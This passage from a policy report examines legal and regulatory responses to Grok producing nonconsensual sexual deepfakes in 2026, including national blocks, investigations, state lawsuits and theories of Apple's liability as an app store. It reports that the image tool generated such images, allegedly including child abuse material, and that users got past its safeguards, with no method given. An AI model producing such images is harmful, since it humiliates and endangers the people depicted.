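The quickest official response was to block Grok nationally. Indonesia did so on January 10, Malaysia on January 11 and the Philippines on January 16. All three restored access after X or xAI promised changes, the Philippines after five days, Malaysia after 12 and Indonesia after 22. A national block covers Grok's website as well as the app, but it applies only in that country and cuts off everyone who used Grok lawfully. People can also evade it with software that disguises their location.

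Regulators started almost as quickly, but they work slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6 percent, but opening a case does not oblige X to change anything. The Commission opened an earlier case against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose its first fine, 120 million euros. In June 2026, five months after the surge, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image tools had violated Canadian privacy law.

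California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating xAI on January 14 and soon demanded that it stop. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites state laws against creating sexually explicit images of people without their consent and against "facilitating or aiding and abetting" their creation. The laws against facilitating matter for Apple because an app store could help people create images that it does not make itself.

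State lawsuits took far longer. Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on November 23, almost 11 months after the surge began. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) described these as the first state lawsuits against the company, so California had evidently not sued by then. The city of Baltimore had sued xAI in March.

Virginia and Oregon accuse SpaceX of misleading people about safety and of profiting from the feature that made the images, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026). In its complaint, Oregon says Grok lacked adequate filters, outside evaluation and testing before release, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. Oregon also cites a rise in the reports of suspected child exploitation that xAI and X sent to the national clearinghouse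 for such cases, from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total includes all of X and a company that starts looking harder also files more reports.

SpaceX replied that it had "acted promptly" to tighten Grok's protections and that the people who made such images had deliberately evaded its safeguards. The Grok app still generated sexual content in late January, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of prompt action. No court has ruled on the allegations.

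*Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, presents the case as brought on behalf of the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company had falsely reassured. Many of the women in the deepfake pictures may never have had an account, but if the states win, a judge could order changes that protect everyone.

Apple can act much faster than a court. It removed ICEBlock within hours, and its exchange with xAI over Grok probably took four weeks at most. But a court can order a company to change the model behind all four routes to Grok's images, and punish it for disobeying. San Francisco's case against undressing websites shows this trade-off. City Attorney David Chiu sued in 2024. By June 2025, ten sites were offline, and one operator, Briver LLC, had accepted a permanent ban and agreed to pay $100,000, according to the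 San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025).

### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information someone else provided. xAI may struggle to use this defense because its own model made the pictures. Senator Wyden, who co-wrote the law, has said it does not cover what generative AI produces.

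Apple made neither the model nor the images, so its position is much stronger. It does not lose the protection by reviewing apps, because Congress wanted services to be able to screen content without becoming liable for whatever they missed. Courts have often applied the law to app stores, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026).

In 2022, a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit with facts close to those of the Grok dispute. Marc Ginsberg, a former US ambassador, had sued Google for keeping the messaging app Telegram in its store although people used it to spread antisemitic threats, which Google's rules forbade. The judge reasoned that whether to carry an app is a publisher's decision. A lawsuit that accused Apple only of failing to remove Grok would probably fail for the same reason, even though Apple had privately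 found that Grok broke its rules.

A company doesn't lose the protection by charging a fee either, but it might by processing payments. In September 2025 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal court in San Jose, allowed lawsuits against Apple, Google and Meta over casino-style games to continue. Players said the companies had helped run illegal gambling by processing purchases of virtual chips and keeping a share. Davila had earlier rejected claims based on hosting and promoting the games, but he held that handling the payments was not publishing. He let the companies appeal immediately.

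This argument applies more strongly to Grok in the period since March 2026 than during the January crisis, because people who subscribe in the app now pay for its image tool through Apple.

### Deception and product liability

Plaintiffs can also get around Section 230 by suing over Apple's own statements. Hadona Diep sued Apple after losing cryptocurrency to a fake wallet app from the App Store. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claims that Apple should have kept the app out, but not her claims that Apple had misled customers by calling the store safe. She still lost because her complaint did not describe those statements precisely enough.

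A state attorney general could bring a stronger case over Grok under the kind of consumer-protection law that Virginia and Oregon used against SpaceX. Apple's January 30 letter to the senators would be valuable evidence because it shows that Apple kept offering the app after finding a violation. Apple could answer that "safe" is too general to be a false promise, that it was enforcing its rules at the time, and that most of its customers were not the people in the pictures.

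A product liability claim would treat Grok as a defective product and Apple as its seller. In 2020 a California appeals court held that Amazon could be liable for an exploding laptop battery that another company had sold through Amazon's site. The court relied on Amazon's control over the sale and found that Section 230 was no defense. Apple has at least as much control over sales in its store.

But courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI, but that company, unlike Apple, had designed the chatbot itself. Product-liability law also developed mainly for physical injuries and damaged property, whereas the harm from Grok's images was mostly humiliation and distress. A product-liability claim is therefore less promising than one based on payments or deception.

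### San Francisco's demand

Chiu brought the payments argument directly to Apple in July 2026. His letters accused Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" the sale of nonconsensual explicit images, according to ABA Journal's *Apple, Google benefit from harmful 'nudify' apps, San Francisco argues*. The theory has three steps:

1. California law penalizes people who help to create or distribute sexually explicit deepfakes, as well as those who make them. A 2025 statute expanded this liability.
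2. Apple helps by hosting the apps, handling purchases inside them and keeping a share of the money.
3. Apple does so knowingly or at least recklessly, especially once the city has told it which apps are involved.

Chiu wanted the companies to remove the apps and stop taking a cut of the payments, according to MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). TechSpot reported that he also demanded recurring reviews to catch replacement apps and gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply. Each violation could carry a $25,000 penalty, which TechSpot describes as the minimum and Malwarebytes as the maximum.

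Apple removed some of the apps within days, but the city is not known to have sued it, so no judge has tested the theory. The part of the theory about hosting is vulnerable to Section 230. Apple could also cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision that social networks had not aided terrorists merely by offering them the same service as everyone else. But that case concerned a federal law, and California's statute may require less proof of intent. The part about payments is stronger if Davila's reasoning survives on appeal.

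The theory would be harder to use against Grok. The 13 apps Chiu named broadly advertised themselves as face-swapping tools, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. People subscribe to Grok for many reasons, so the city would have trouble showing that Apple knew what a particular payment was for. The California laws cover sexually explicit material, so they would also leave out most of the bikini pictures from January.

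### Laws on undressing tools and app stores

The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones. It covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The removal duty applies to services that mainly offer a forum for users' content, such as X. The App Store distributes apps, and the law has no procedure for asking a store to remove one. On the day the removal duty took effect, UltraViolet accused the app stores of disregarding the act, but the act appears to impose no duty on Apple to remove Grok.

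British law offers a more direct route. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order app stores and internet providers to restrict access to a service that has broken the law and refuses to comply. A court could force Apple to withdraw X in Britain, though only as a last resort. The power is harder to use against the Grok app, because Ofcom said in February that the act did not let it investigate images made in the standalone Grok service.

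The British government also announced in January that it would ban undressing apps by making it an offense for companies to supply tools designed to make NCII. As described, the offense would cover an app built for undressing people more clearly than a general-purpose chatbot. The final wording would determine whether Apple "supplies" the apps it distributes.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms, including the App Store, to assess and reduce serious risks such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. In October 2025, before the Grok crisis, the European Commission asked Apple and Google how they dealt with the risk of people downloading undressing apps. The act does not require Apple to check everything in advance, but Apple can lose its protection from liability if it learns that something in its store is illegal and fails to act quickly.

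EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to ban AI systems that make NCII or CSAM, and gave companies until December 2 to comply. The ban targets those who put such systems on the market or use them. It could still affect Apple indirectly, because a notice about an illegal tool would give Apple a reason to remove the app.

Utah, Texas and Louisiana passed laws in 2025 that require app stores to check customers' ages and get a parent's consent before a child downloads an app. The laws do not require stores to test what an AI model produces, and parental consent is little help when an app's age rating is wrong, as in the Tech Transparency Project's October survey. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment.

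### Pressure on Apple after April

Campaigners who had appealed directly to Apple in January later turned to prosecutors. On May 19, UltraViolet's sister organization UltraViolet Action and a coalition of 55 groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026). UltraViolet said that "the time has passed to appeal to the conscience" of the companies' chief executives.

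The letter went to the association that represents all 56 state and territorial attorneys general. In it, UltraViolet (2026) appealed especially to the 47 who had warned technology and financial companies about sexual deepfakes in August 2025. It complained that neither Apple nor Google had explained why it left up many of the apps that researchers found in January, and added that Google had later restored many of those it removed. The complaint about explanations is fair, and most attorneys general could act on it, because they can demand internal documents before deciding whether to sue.

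UltraViolet followed up with a petition, which Sherman said more than 12,000 people had signed. UltraViolet's *Sign the Letter to AGs* argues that attorneys general are the right people to take on Apple because they "took on social media giant Meta--and won." Meta had agreed in August to pay $17 billion to settle claims by a bipartisan group of states. The settlement shows how much pressure states can exert together, but it is not a court ruling, and the litigation concerned social media addiction, not apps made by another company. No attorney general is known to have sued Apple over undressing apps.

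Members of Congress also kept writing to Apple. On April 1, Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, wrote to the company about undressing apps (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026), and in July he wrote about its age ratings. He argued that companies that let others distribute or advertise undressing apps become "complicit in these harms" (Office of Senator Ossoff, *Sen. Ossoff Pressing Big Tech Over Sexual Exploitation of Children Online*).

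Senators Wyden, Markey and Luján took up the subject again on November 18 in a letter to Apple, Google and Meta. They questioned whether the stores could "identify repeat offenders, disrupt coordinated networks, and monitor apps after approval," according to Wyden's office. These questions are better targeted than their January demand because they address the part of enforcement where Apple has done worst.

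According to the letter to Meta published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), AI Forensics had matched the network of disguised apps to more than 84,000 ads on Meta's platforms, and some of the apps revealed their sexual features only to people who arrived through an ad. Apple's reviewers could follow those ads to see the hidden features.

Apple has given only a public statement so far. It described its removals and said the researchers had used older software without its current parental controls and age ratings, according to MacDailyNews. That might explain some of the results for children's accounts, but not how the apps passed review. Apple's formal answers are due on December 9.

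The senators can't compel Apple to answer a letter. That may soon change. Sherman notes that Democrats will have a majority in the Senate in the new Congress, and the majority controls the committees, which can subpoena documents and testimony. Obvious requests would include the moderation plan Apple received from xAI and any tests of the revised Grok app.

### The case against making app stores liable

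Liability could make Apple remove too many apps. A store earns only a small commission from most apps, while wrongly keeping one could bring a large penalty. If an app brings Apple $1,000 a year, a $25,000 penalty would equal 25 years of that income. Apple would have good reason to remove an app that was probably lawful, and the developer and its users would bear most of the loss.

Something similar happened after Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 for services that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Craigslist, a classified-ads site, closed its personal ads in the United States rather than accept the risk, although most people had used them lawfully. Among AI image tools, the lawful apps likely to be lost would be virtual fitting rooms, art apps and general photo editors like those in the October survey.

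Liability would also strengthen Apple's role as gatekeeper, which Sweeney and others want to weaken. Apple could cite a legal duty to screen apps as a reason to keep exclusive control of the iPhone. The cost of testing might also discourage competition, because Apple can afford more of it than a small rival store can. Officials would gain a new threat to use against apps they disliked, and the removal of ICEBlock shows that they may not need to apply much pressure.

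These objections are strong against a general duty to keep harmful apps out, but weaker against a rule that makes a store liable only if it keeps offering a specific app after receiving evidence that the app makes illegal images. Such a rule should give the developer a chance to respond and let a court review an official's demand. Otherwise the store would still have a strong incentive to remove any app an official complained about. Holding Apple to its own public promises is less likely to make it remove too many apps, because Apple could comply by describing its review process more accurately.

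The states are pursuing conflicting aims with Apple. In November, 32 states and the District of Columbia urged the Supreme Court to reject an Apple appeal in its long dispute with Epic, according to MacDailyNews' *Bipartisan coalition of 32 U.S. States backs Epic Games at Supreme Court* (2026). Apple wants to overturn a finding that it defied a court order to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. The states' position would give developers more freedom from Apple, but it could also weaken San Francisco's theory, because Apple would handle fewer payments for AI apps if more customers paid elsewhere.
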